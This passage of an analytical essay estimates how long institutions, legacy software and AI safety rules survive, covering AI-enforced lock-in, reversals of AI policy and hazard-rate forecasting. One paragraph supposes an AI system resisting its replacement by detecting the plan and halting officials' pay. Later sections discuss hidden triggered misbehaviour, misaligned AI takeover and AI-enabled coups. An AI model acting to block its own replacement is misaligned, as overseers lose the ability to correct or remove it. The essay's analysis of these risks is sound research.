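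AI also makes old systems cheaper to maintain. A model that can read COBOL can repair COBOL programs, so the retirement of human experts becomes a weaker reason to replace the software. Falling costs could therefore keep some systems in use longer while leading to the replacement of others.

AI will probably raise the hazard for old systems that have a single owner, so past survival rates are likely to overstate how long those systems will last. The size of the increase is uncertain because the evidence from 2025 and 2026 mostly concerns what models can do and what companies plan. When GAO reported on the federal systems, the Interior Department planned to finish modernising its system in August 2027, Transportation in 2030 and Agriculture in 2031. One test of AI's effect is whether projects like these, which have tended to run late for decades, finish early, as they should if AI has made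 replacement much cheaper. The effect on IPv4 should be smaller, because millions of networks would still need to switch together even if programming were cheaper.

### From dependence to enforcement

Software persists because people maintain it or depend on it too much to let it go. In 2016 a programmer deleted left-pad, an 11-line package, from a public library of code, and thousands of projects that relied on it stopped working properly. People restored the package because they needed it, and Valiev and colleagues recount that the problem was resolved within hours.

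An AI system that enforces rules could gain the same kind of protection. If hospitals and employers connected their records to a system that decided who qualified for a benefit, removing it would become expensive. But their dependence would protect the system more than it would protect any particular rule, because the government could keep the system and change the income limit for the benefit, much as developers rewrite the code behind an interface. Experience with COBOL and IPv4 is therefore a much stronger reason to expect AI systems to become hard to remove than to expect the rules they enforce to become hard to change.

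The comparison also fails if an AI system can resist being replaced. With access to government messages and control over payments, it might be able to detect a plan to replace it and stop paying the officials preparing that plan, which a COBOL program can't do. Its hazard could then fall with age even if the people subject to its rules no longer wanted it and could easily afford an alternative.

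## How AI-enforced institutions could lower their own risk over time

A bank's payment system becomes hard to remove without anyone planning it, because other programs come to depend on it. An institution with advanced AI could lower its hazard rate deliberately. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes how a government might train an AI system to understand a constitution, with the goal of enforcing it. The government would then give the system authority over the police and the army, whose robots and software would obey the same constitution. It would also keep backup copies of the system and check later versions against the original, which MacAskill compares to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means.

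The plan assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *AGI and Lock-in* describes as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. The plan also assumes the AGI is aligned, meaning it pursues the goals its makers intended.

### What lock-in means

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call a feature of the world locked in at a particular time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes have a non-trivial probability afterwards. The probabilities are those of an imaginary observer who has watched millions of similar civilisations but still can't predict things like the weather.

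Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) instead used the term for a future whose key aspects are almost impossible to change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman avoid this definition because it requires saying who could make the change, which is difficult if the world is run by AI systems built not to want it. They admit that their own definition does not distinguish a rash decision to fix society's values from a careful one that people are unlikely to revise.

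Lock-in in this sense does not require any institution to last. Human extinction, for example, is a lock-in event that ends every human institution. An institution could also last while locking in very little else. A parliament that nobody could abolish, but that voters could use to change any law, could have a hazard rate near zero and still leave almost everything else open to change.

### Removing past causes of failure

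Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman examine four reasons governments have fallen: foreign intervention, ageing and death, new technology, and internal rebellion. They argue that AGI could remove or weaken all four for a "dominant institution", one with uncontested military and economic power and as many loyal AI systems as it needs.

Foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years. Foreign countries can also weaken a regime without attacking it. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in Econlib (2005) that totalitarian states have to expose their future leaders to the outside world to keep up with rivals, and that this undermines those leaders' faith in the system. A world government would have no foreign rivals, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are unsure about cybersecurity because one hack might do worldwide damage where power is centralised. MacAskill suggests that even without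 a world government, two countries could keep a treaty indefinitely if each could verify that all of the other's military and police AIs would obey it.

Death forces every human ruler to hand over power, often to someone with different aims. AI systems need not die, and medicine might eventually stop human ageing too. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who copies his mind into computers and fills the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that such copies could come into conflict, because human goals are partly selfish and each copy might pursue its own happiness. An AI designed to care only about the institution's goal might avoid this. Ending ageing may also matter less than it seems, since Sandberg estimated that it would add only about four years to the average dictator's rule.

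New technologies can favour new values, as when farming led to more hierarchical societies. This effect would end at technological maturity, the hypothetical point at which every major technology exists. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think the effect could stop mattering much earlier, because no invention is likely to let a powerless group overtake a coalition that is already far ahead. But the coalition must keep its technological lead. If it chose a less capable kind of AI because that AI's goals were more stable, it would have to prevent everyone else from building a more capable one.

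Internal rebellions succeed when soldiers and officials join them or stand aside, or when the rebels can defeat even a regime whose forces stay loyal. Aligned AI soldiers would remove the first danger, because they would not stop fighting as much of the Syrian army did in 2024. The institution could guard against the second by assigning an AI to watch each person. Renting about as much computing power as a human brain has cost around $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, watching 8 billion people constantly would cost $700 trillion a year, several times the output of the world economy. But the price of computing has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade, and a similar fall would bring the annual cost down to between $2 trillion and $120 trillion within ten years. Much less surveillance might be enough, because the institution would mainly need to stop people from building weapons of mass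 destruction or a rival power, or from escaping into space.

Surveillance alone doesn't stop a rebellion. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, stresses that autocrats still need people to use force for them, and those people can shirk, defect or disobey. Not every regime can count on better technology to solve this. In a mathematical model by Gomes (2026), a deeply autocratic regime can have fast AI progress as long as its surveillance is effective. If its surveillance is ineffective, deeper autocracy goes with declining AI technology and falling output.

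Replacing the police and army with machines would solve Lian's problem, but it would leave enormous power with the few people who control the machines. The institution could then face betrayal by those few insiders instead of by thousands of soldiers. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that heads of state, military officials or the leaders of AI projects could use advanced AI to seize power, even in established democracies. It recommends checking AI systems for secret loyalties.

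### How confident the proponents are

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think their argument that a dominant institution could prevent outside disruption is solid, but are less certain about alignment. They are especially confident that a civilisation could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could give up economic growth and new technology if necessary. Leaving aside alien civilisations, they think it is more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, and they believe the arguments robustly support a probability of at least 20%.

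These estimates concern what is feasible and are weak evidence of what will happen. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Orwell would hate AI* (2024), even the most successful totalitarian regimes have rarely lasted more than a few decades. The article does not present a permanent one as the most likely future. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview of the problem, also notes that several unlikely steps would have to precede such a regime.

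MacAskill thinks events this century are fairly likely to have lasting effects. He expects them to reduce the variance in the future's value by about a third, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. His estimate also includes events that shape the future without making any one regime permanent.

### Buying stability gradually

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that an AI-enforced institution could first invest enough to last a few decades, then use that time to extend its expected life to a few centuries. This spreads out the investment and lets the institution begin before anyone has invented all the technology it will eventually need.

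An AI-enforced institution could also postpone deciding what to preserve. A group unsure of its values might begin by preventing wars and coups, and lock in particular laws only after centuries of reflection. There might then be no identifiable moment of lock-in, even if the outcome eventually became very stable.

If AI made everyone extremely rich, people might willingly give up some further growth for stability. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think getting powerful groups to agree is a much bigger obstacle than cost, but they speculate that AI could help here too, by enforcing a compromise that none of the groups could later abandon.

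### Lock-in escape velocity

MacAskill gives a more specific version of gradual investment. Suppose the leaders of a world government will very probably stay in power for ten years. They use that time to make another twenty years very likely, then use those twenty to make another forty very likely, and so on. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

He doesn't give a probability for "very likely", and the result depends heavily on it. The table compares three cases. In the first, each stage has a 10% chance of failure. In the second, the chance starts at 10% and halves at every stage. The third adds to the second a risk of 0.01% a year that the institution can never reduce.

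| Stages completed | Years survived | Survival, 10% failure at each stage | Survival, failure chance halves | Survival, halving plus 0.01% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 70 | 73% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 310 | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| 10 | 10,230 | 35% | 81% | 29% |
| 17 | 1.3 million | 17% | 81% | Almost 0% |

In the first case, the hazard drops from about 1% a year in the first decade to 0.002% a year in the tenth stage, because the same chance of failure is spread over a much longer period. The institution becomes far more durable with age, but its chance of survival still tends to zero. Half of such institutions would fall within about 950 years.

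In the second case, the chances of failure at all future stages add up to only 20%, and the chance of never failing is about 81%.

The cumulative hazard grows without limit in the first case but stays finite in the second. An institution has some chance of lasting forever only if its cumulative hazard is finite.

In practice, however, the speed at which risk accumulates can matter more than whether this condition is met. Suppose the chance of failure is 10% at the first stage, 5% at the second, 3.3% at the third and so on, with 10% divided by the number of the stage. The sum of these chances grows without limit, so the institution is certain to fall eventually. But its chance of survival drops below one half only after more than 500 stages, when its age in years would have over 150 digits.

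The second case is also demanding. Each stage is twice as long as the last, so halving the chance of failure per stage means cutting the yearly hazard to a quarter. By the tenth stage, which lasts 5,120 years, the hazard can be only about 4 in 100 million a year. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying humanity or permanently ending civilisation this century, or roughly one in a million a year. That risk alone would exceed the allowed hazard once the eighth stage begins, after 1,270 years.

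The institution would therefore have to be much sturdier than humanity is today, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that it could be. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by filling the sky with dust, and AI systems could run on nuclear power until sunlight returned.

Even a very long record would not show clearly which kind of institution it came from. The second kind is 2.3 times as likely as the first to survive ten stages. Someone who initially thought the two kinds equally likely would be only 70% confident, after an institution had survived 10,000 years, that it was the second kind.

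MacAskill infers that the point of no return could come well before the technology for indefinite control exists, and thinks escape velocity is probably already possible. He suggests that the American founders might have achieved it, if liberal values from their constitution one day shape AI-enforced institutions worldwide. But he chose this example with hindsight. Most national constitutions have ended within about twenty years, though their drafters also hoped to preserve their values.

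### Risks the institution cannot remove

The table's last column shows the effect of a small common-cause risk, such as a flaw in every copy of the system. An extra risk of 0.01% a year makes little difference for the first three centuries, but lowers the chance of surviving 10,230 years from 81% to 29%. Because each stage is longer than the last, the same yearly risk adds up to more in each one, reaching a 40% chance of failure in the tenth.

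Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reply that the institution could learn from each mistake it noticed and become less likely to repeat it. That should work for local failures but would not help with one that ends the institution the first time it happens. The institution would have to find and remove such dangers in advance.

Imperfect alignment could be one of them. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the original AI system has a hidden flaw that will eventually bring the institution down. In the second case, this would cut the chance of lasting forever from 81% to 65%, however well later stages went.

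Testing might not reveal that an AI system would misbehave. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe a system that misbehaves only when it sees the factors of a certain very large number. The system could easily check that the factors were right, but its testers could not find them and so could not test for the misbehavior. Finnveden and his coauthors suggest supervising the system closely whenever it encounters something its testers could not have produced, and developing tools that reveal its goals directly.

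They also argue that a dominant institution would need to solve only an easier version of the alignment problem. Human-level AI would be enough, and without competitors the institution could run slow, expensive safety checks. Its AI systems could also differ somewhat from its founders in their values, as long as they preserved the founders' values better than many generations of human successors would.

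If alignment failed, the result might still be lock-in. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect that misaligned AI systems would then probably rule the world, so people would not necessarily regain control if one institution fell.

### Rivals that keep up

An institution also fails to reach escape velocity if its rivals' attacks improve as fast as its defences. The hazard might then stay at 1% a year, which would give the institution a 90% chance of surviving its first ten years but only a 5% chance of reaching year 310.

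In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky considers competition between societies the source of change that technology is least likely to remove, but he gives three reasons it might still end. The first society to develop advanced AI could gain a lead equivalent to several centuries within months. The major powers could agree to divide up the galaxy and leave one another alone. Or settlements in space might be much easier to defend than to attack, so whoever arrived first could keep them.

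In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) respond to Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman. They observe that no institution in history has been dominant in the required sense, and see no obvious path to one if AGI emerges in liberal democracies. Elections, separated powers and individual rights exist largely to prevent such dominance. People who disagree can already make binding deals through contracts and laws, and it is unclear why they would want AI to make those deals permanent. Goldstein and Salib also question whether AI would end the threat of revolution, since new weapons could strengthen citizens and AI agents might have goals that conflict with the rulers' goals.

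The historical point is weaker than it looks. For most of history, no government could communicate with the whole world or send troops across it quickly, so *AGI and Lock-in* treats the absence of a world government so far as little evidence about the future. The argument about incentives is stronger, because showing that a dominant institution would be stable on technical grounds does not explain why powerful groups would agree to create it. However, a country with a large enough lead would not need their agreement.

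### Hanson's doubts about central control

The economist Robin Hanson criticised an earlier version of MacAskill's argument in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022). He argues that firms, cities and nations have no natural lifespan, yet their values often change greatly. Software can be copied forever, but it also changes and rots. Nor does immortality give anyone power over others, since immortal beings could keep competing. Hanson concludes that MacAskill needs a scenario in which one AI suddenly becomes more capable than all of humanity, which he doubts will happen. Even then, he expects competition from alien civilisations in roughly a billion years.

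In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson suggests that the whole world could decay as old software does. Legal codes already grow tangled and hard to change in a similar way. Competitors can replace a decaying company, but a world government would have none.

The survival data only partly support this. The hazard rose with age among young premodern states but hardly changed in listed companies' first decade or two. Hanson knows the company data, and bases his claim that firms rot on evidence that older firms grow more slowly. An institution could decline in this way for a long time without collapsing, particularly if it had no rivals.

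Resets could prevent some of this decay inside the AI system, but the laws and procedures around it would also need simplifying from time to time.

MacAskill's 2025 essay relies less on one AI suddenly overtaking everyone. A country could first use AI to enforce a constitution within its own borders, and lasting defensive advantages could protect several powers at once. But he still thinks very fast growth could turn a small lead into a decisive one, so disagreement about the speed of AI progress remains important.

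Hanson has since qualified his view in *Beware Competent World Govt*. He still thinks a world government of any existing kind probably wouldn't last long, but he worries about one based on futarchy, a system he favours, in which people choose measurable goals and betting markets predict which policies will achieve them. If such a government's goal were to preserve itself for as long as possible, it might be very good at preventing rivals from emerging.

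### Rulers who change their minds

People who hold lasting power might decide to give it up or use it differently. If the chance of this were 0.1% each year, half of such regimes would end or change course within about 700 years, even if they were secure against everyone else. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that almost nobody may want to create an institution whose goals they could never revise.

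MacAskill agrees that a dictator could reflect and later cede power, but thinks it unlikely. Moral progress often depends on hearing opposing arguments and having to answer them, and a dictator can avoid both. Future technology might also let people edit their own beliefs. A religious zealot could use it to make himself unable to doubt, and an ambitious politician might do the same to prove his loyalty to a party.

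People might also unintentionally stop changing their minds. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) models a group of people and AI systems that learn from one another. The outcome depends on the product of three quantities: the number of agents minus one, how much people trust AI, and how much AI trusts people. The group's beliefs converged on the truth when this product was 0.9, but settled on a false answer in all 15 simulations when it was 1.1. In a group of 101, the product reaches the critical value of 1 when both levels of trust are 0.1.

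The model is too simplified for its exact threshold to apply to a real government. But it suggests that rulers could become more certain over time without learning anything new, if their AI advisers learn from them and then repeat their opinions back to them.

### More shocks in each year

AI could also make the first ten years harder to survive. Wars and shifts of power often follow from new technologies and social changes, which AI could speed up. Suppose an institution faces a 1% risk from each year's worth of change at today's pace. If change became ten times as fast, its chance of surviving a decade would drop from 90% to 37%.

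But faster change need not increase the total risk. If the danger comes from new inventions, and 300 years' worth of them remain before technological maturity, the chance of surviving them all is about 5% whether they arrive over 300 years or 30. If they arrive faster, the danger comes earlier and the hazard then falls sooner.

The turmoil would also give leaders a reason to entrench themselves. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that people might have to make society much more stable just to stay safe and in power for their own lifetimes. Once they had set up surveillance and checks on important AI systems, making their rule last many times longer might take little extra effort. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) similarly argue that a period of enormous change could leave behind regimes that last an extremely long time.

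### Keeping the future open

The same arithmetic applies to a society that wants to avoid lock-in. If it had a fixed 0.1% chance each year of entering a permanent state, it would have about a 1 in 20,000 chance of remaining open for 10,000 years. Karnofsky similarly notes that an open society keeps getting chances to choose lock-in, while a society that has chosen it may never get a chance to reverse the decision.

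But this assumes the yearly risk stays the same. An open society could also lower its hazard over time, for instance by strengthening the courts and elections that Goldstein and Salib emphasise. Openness would have a chance of lasting forever only if its cumulative hazard stayed finite.

MacAskill's *Bootstrapping to viatopia* proposes short steps to gain time for reflection. The leading country might pause frontier AI development for a month, then extend the pause if its leaders needed longer to decide what to do. A global convention could adopt a constitution for one year and renegotiate it before it expired. A one-month pause would be much easier to agree on than one lasting decades, but a commenter on the proposal warns that opponents might resist even a month if they expected repeated extensions.

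In MacAskill's related idea of a "long reflection", humanity would spend centuries debating its values before doing anything irreversible. Hanson's deeper worry is that a central power strong enough to hold back competition for that long might also be able to impose its own values permanently.

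## What has happened to early AI rules and commitments

Existing AI arrangements are ordinary laws, public bodies and company policies, and AI systems do not yet enforce any institution. Most of these arrangements are less than four years old, but some have already ended, which allows a first rough estimate of their hazard rate.

### Ten arrangements

A list of the best-known cases would probably contain too many dramatic failures, so cases should be chosen by how they began, regardless of what happened to them later. The table covers arrangements that began before 2026. It includes the main rules that the US federal government, California and the European Union made for developers of the most advanced AI models or for exporters of the chips those models need, and the institutes that the American and British governments founded to test such models. It also includes the two oldest company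 safety frameworks, Anthropic's and OpenAI's, and any control that a nonprofit holds over either company. Choosing the main rules still takes some judgement.

Each arrangement's duration runs from its signature or publication to the date in the outcome column. For an arrangement that has not ended, the column gives the date of the latest record showing it in force.

| Arrangement | Start | What would count as reversal | Outcome | Years observed | Age at first weakening |
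|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI nonprofit's control of its company | Mar 2019 | Loss of power to appoint the board | Standing, Oct 2025 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| US controls on chip exports to China | Oct 2022 | Repeal of the licensing rules | Standing, Dec 2025 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Sep 2023 | Withdrawal without a successor | Standing, Dec 2026 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Oct 2023 | Revocation | Ended, Jan 2025 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
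| US AI Safety Institute | Nov 2023 | Closure | Standing, Sep 2025 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| UK AI Safety Institute | Nov 2023 | Closure | Standing, Nov 2026 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Dec 2023 | Withdrawal without a successor | Standing, Sep 2026 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| EU AI Act | Jun 2024 | Repeal | Standing, Oct 2026 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| US AI diffusion rule | Jan 2025 | Rescission | Ended, May 2025 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
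| California's SB 53 | Sep 2025 | Repeal, or defeat by a court or Congress | Standing, Feb 2026 | 0.4 | None |

The diffusion rule would have limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could import. SB 53 requires developers of the most powerful models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks.

The last column gives the age at which the people in charge first removed, delayed or softened a duty, narrowed a mission or ended the arrangement. Britain's institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025 and dropped bias from its priorities. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework so that it could relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit kept the power to appoint the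 company's board but exchanged its claim on profits above the investors' caps for a stake of about 26%.

### Two reversals in 25 years of observation

Two of the ten arrangements ended in a combined 25 years of observation, an estimated hazard of 8% a year (95% interval 1% to 29%). At 1%, half of such arrangements would still be in force after about 70 years, while at 29%, half would end in less than two and a half years. If the other eight were all still in force in early December 2026, the total observation time would be 29 years and the estimate would fall to about 7%.

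Both reversals happened in an arrangement's first two years. The hazard was 13% a year in that period, based on 15.9 years of observation, and zero afterwards, based on 9.1 years. This is only weak evidence that arrangements harden with age. If the hazard were the same at every age, both reversals would still fall in the first two years about 40% of the time, because most of the observation comes from that period. OpenAI's nonprofit alone accounts for half of the later observation.

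The two reversals also weren't independent. President Biden's administration issued the diffusion rule a week before leaving office, and President Trump's administration ended both it and the executive order within four months of taking over, without needing a vote in Congress. The reversals are closer to one event, a change of government, than to two separate failures, so the true uncertainty is even larger than the interval indicates.

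Ten arrangements are too few to show whether AI rules become more durable with age. If the hazard were 12% a year in the first two years and 6% afterwards, a study would need about 400 arrangement-years in each age band to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The table has 25 in total. It also cannot separate the effect of age from that of the 2024 election, or show whether a law is more durable than a company policy.

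### When weakening counts as reversal

The estimate depends heavily on what counts as the end.

| Definition of reversal | Reversals | Years observed | Hazard per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal end | 2 | 25.0 | 8% | 1–29% |
| Formal end or loss of the central commitment | 3 | 24.2 | 12% | 3–36% |
| Formal end, or any weakening or delay | 9 | 19.1 | 47% | 22–89% |

Under the widest definition of an event, the hazard is 45% a year in the first two years and 51% a year afterwards, so it no longer appears to fall with age. Only SB 53 has had no event, and its record covers five months.

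The extra event in the second row is Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitment to pause. Its original policy set out capability levels and the safeguards each would require. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company had committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0 removed this language and turned some of the stricter future safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry.

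Observers disagree about whether this was a reversal. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Williams and Freund were also concerned at first, but point out that the pause had always been conditional. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and the second version, of October 2024, extended the exception to cases where a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. This extension is the first weakening in the table. Anyone who had relied on the pause lost it in 2026 at the latest, so the second definition is the right one for them.

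The EU AI Act is a harder case because one amendment both weakened and strengthened it. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* of 8 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, by 16 months to December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products by 12 months to August 2028. It also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

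*Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, finds that the amendment rolled back nothing already in force. This is slightly too generous, because companies had been required since February 2025 to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now they need only take measures to support this. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the amendment, arguing that the law is still too demanding and that the EU has mainly gained time. The amendment also introduced new bans, so it was not simply a weakening. Nor were the changes to US chip controls, which were tightened on some occasions.

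### What could make an AI rule harden

A company that has already spent money complying with a rule has less reason to seek its repeal. When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, it kept the safeguards it had built. These include programs that block dangerous questions about biological and chemical weapons, which it has run since May 2025 and describes as affordable (Anthropic, 2026). The EU likewise kept most of the duties already in force and postponed some that had not yet taken effect.

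This pattern fits true hardening, in which spending on compliance makes a duty easier to keep. But rule-makers also tend to schedule the easy duties first, so those already in force may have been safer from the start. Executive Order 14110 is a counterexample to the pattern, because its reporting requirements were already in effect when it was revoked, and the revocation ended them.

A rule can also gain protection when others copy it. Eleven more companies have adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, according to Williams and Freund, and the frameworks have informed SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Anthropic can rewrite its own policy but can't repeal those laws, so the basic duty to publish a framework may outlast any company's commitment to it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, sets out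 principles for further legislation.

Staff with a stake in a rule can defend it from inside, so the fate of OpenAI's preparedness team matters for its framework. The *Financial Times* reported that the company had disbanded the team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

Courts and law enforcers matter most where an arrangement has legal force. OpenAI announced a plan in December 2024 to end its nonprofit's control, then abandoned the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. No comparable official could have stopped Anthropic from changing a voluntary policy. SB 53 has the force of law, but courts could block it, and a December 2025 executive order instructed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

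Foreign partners can make a rule harder to drop, but only the parts of it they also adopt. Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own controls on chipmaking equipment in 2023, so those controls would not automatically end if the United States allowed sales of its own equipment. In December 2025, Trump decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China, which did not require a foreign partner's agreement.

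### What could keep the risk high

Competition gives companies a constant reason to weaken expensive commitments. Anthropic argues that if it paused while its rivals did not, it would fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund agree that the problem is real, but worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. Competitive pressure may grow as a policy ages, because safeguards for more capable models cost more. OpenAI's new monitoring, for example, adds about 20% to its computing costs, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

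Rules tied to technical thresholds can also become outdated. Anthropic found its capability thresholds much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results weren't enough to show that it was high. By the time longer laboratory studies finished, more powerful models were available.

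The company's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research changed even faster. In February 2026 it became the ability to compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. By August it had been updated again, according to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, judged it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

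A safety rule is often at greatest risk just before an expensive duty takes effect. The Commerce Department announced the end of the diffusion rule two days before companies had to comply. The EU's postponement of its high-risk rules took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before they would have applied. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act – Implementation timeline*, the bodies writing the technical standards for those rules missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They had published only one standard by October 2026. Anthropic explained that it was restructuring its policy before reaching the higher capability levels, which required safeguards that one company might be unable to provide.

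These cases resemble the agency with five years of guaranteed funding, whose risk peaks when its renewal is decided. A quiet period before the first deadline is therefore weak evidence of durability. The next such deadline for the EU rules on high-risk systems is in late 2027, when the law will be more than three years old.

OpenAI's framework passed a test of this kind in 2026. On 1 September the company rated its model Astra as the first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that with suitable tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI applied the framework and required stronger safeguards for release. But the company was already rewriting the framework by then, so the event both tested it and led to its revision.

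A company may also do voluntarily what its rules no longer require. On 30 November 2026, nine months after dropping the pause commitment, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This pause is too recent for the table. If the company ends it because the safety work is complete, a later study should count that as a success rather than a reversal.

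### Years or generations of models

AI rules might age with technical progress rather than with time. Progress could be measured by the length of software task that the leading model can complete, expressed as the time a human programmer would need. The newsletter Understanding AI gives 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. By this measure, Executive Order 14110 lasted through about 3.3 doublings of task length (a tenfold increase), and Anthropic's pause commitment lasted through about 7.5.

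This scale is little help for later rules. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides another way to convert calendar time into technical age. METR estimates that the capabilities of Anthropic's models on well-specified tasks are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central figure as 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other choices of method give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI's help with research.

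Under the central estimate, a rule in force from October 2025 to October 2026 went through 1.9 years of progress at the old pace. This adjustment adds about 4.4 years to the table's 25 years of observation, because only the surviving arrangements were observed after October 2025. The hazard falls from 8% per calendar year to 6.8% per year of old-pace progress, a trivial change given the interval.

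The choice between measuring time by the calendar and by technical progress matters more for forecasts. If reversals follow the calendar, an arrangement with a hazard of 8% a year has a 67% chance of lasting five more years. If they follow technical progress, and progress stays at 1.9 times the old pace, the hazard is 13% a calendar year and the chance drops to 52%.

Neither calendar time nor model progress is the right clock for every arrangement. The executive order ended because of an election, whose date had nothing to do with the models then available. Anthropic's policy seems to follow the technology more closely. Anthropic revised it three times in its first two years and five times between February and July 2026, though some of the later revisions may have only tidied up a major rewrite. A forecaster could use calendar years for the risk from elections and model progress for the risk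 that a threshold becomes outdated, then add the two hazards. Counting releases would be a poor way to measure model progress, because companies decide what to call a new generation.

### Estimating the risk for a new rule

A forecast for a new rule should start with the reversal rate for its class. The four arrangements that US federal agencies or presidents created without new legislation had two formal reversals in 6.6 years, or 30% a year. The three company arrangements had none in 12.5 years. Both records are too short to use alone, so a forecaster should adjust them towards the overall rate of 8%. One simple method is to add ten imaginary years at that rate, with 0.8 reversals, to each record. The estimate for federal executive action becomes 2.8 reversals in 16.6 years, or 17% a year, and the estimate for company arrangements becomes about 4%. The ten years is a judgement, and a longer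 record of similar non-AI rules would be better. If there is no relevant record, Laplace's rule gives a starting point.

The next step is to lower the estimate as the rule survives. The gamma-frailty formula for a population also works for an observer of one rule:

estimated hazard = m / (1 + v·(m·t + h))

Here m is the class rate, t is the rule's age and v measures how much hazards vary within the class. The new term, h, is the extra cumulative hazard that an average rule in the class would have faced from real attempts at repeal.

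Suppose m is 17% a year, v is 1, and a serious repeal attempt would have ended half of all new rules in the class. Then h is 1.

| Age of rule | Estimated hazard, no serious attempt | Estimated hazard, one failed attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% | 7.8% |
| 5 | 9.2% | 6.0% |
| 10 | 6.3% | 4.6% |

Surviving the attempt is about as much evidence that a rule will last as six years without a challenge. Surviving a bill that would have ended only one such rule in fifty is about as much evidence as six weeks without one. The forecaster should therefore estimate what chance an attempt had before it failed, based on who backed it, how many votes they had and how much they stood to gain.

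Executive Order 14110's survival under Biden was weak evidence of durability, because he had issued it himself. The failed plan to end the OpenAI nonprofit's control is much better evidence, because the nonprofit kept its power over the board even though the company's own leaders wanted the change and investors had billions of dollars at stake. A failed attempt to change a rule is also more informative than survival of a general shock, such as a democracy surviving a recession, because the attempt tests the rule directly.

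Forecasts need a separate adjustment for known dates when the risk jumps. An executive order might face a hazard of 2% a year while its author is in office, but a 50% chance of revocation when a president from the other party takes over. If there is a 50% chance of such a handover in two years, the order has a 96% chance of lasting until that date and a 72% chance of lasting beyond it. Spreading the handover risk evenly over time would overstate the risk before that date and understate it on the day. A compliance deadline can produce a similar jump in risk. An AI system that could block its own replacement would need a different forecast.

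A rule can end up weaker even when an attempt to repeal it fails. OpenAI's nonprofit, for example, kept its power over the board but gave up its old claim on profits. Someone who depends on one duty should estimate that duty's hazard separately, starting from how often similar duties lapse, are narrowed or are postponed. A company deciding whether to prepare for the EU's high-risk rules needs to estimate the chance that they will be postponed again before December 2027, which may be far higher than the chance that the EU repeals the AI Act.
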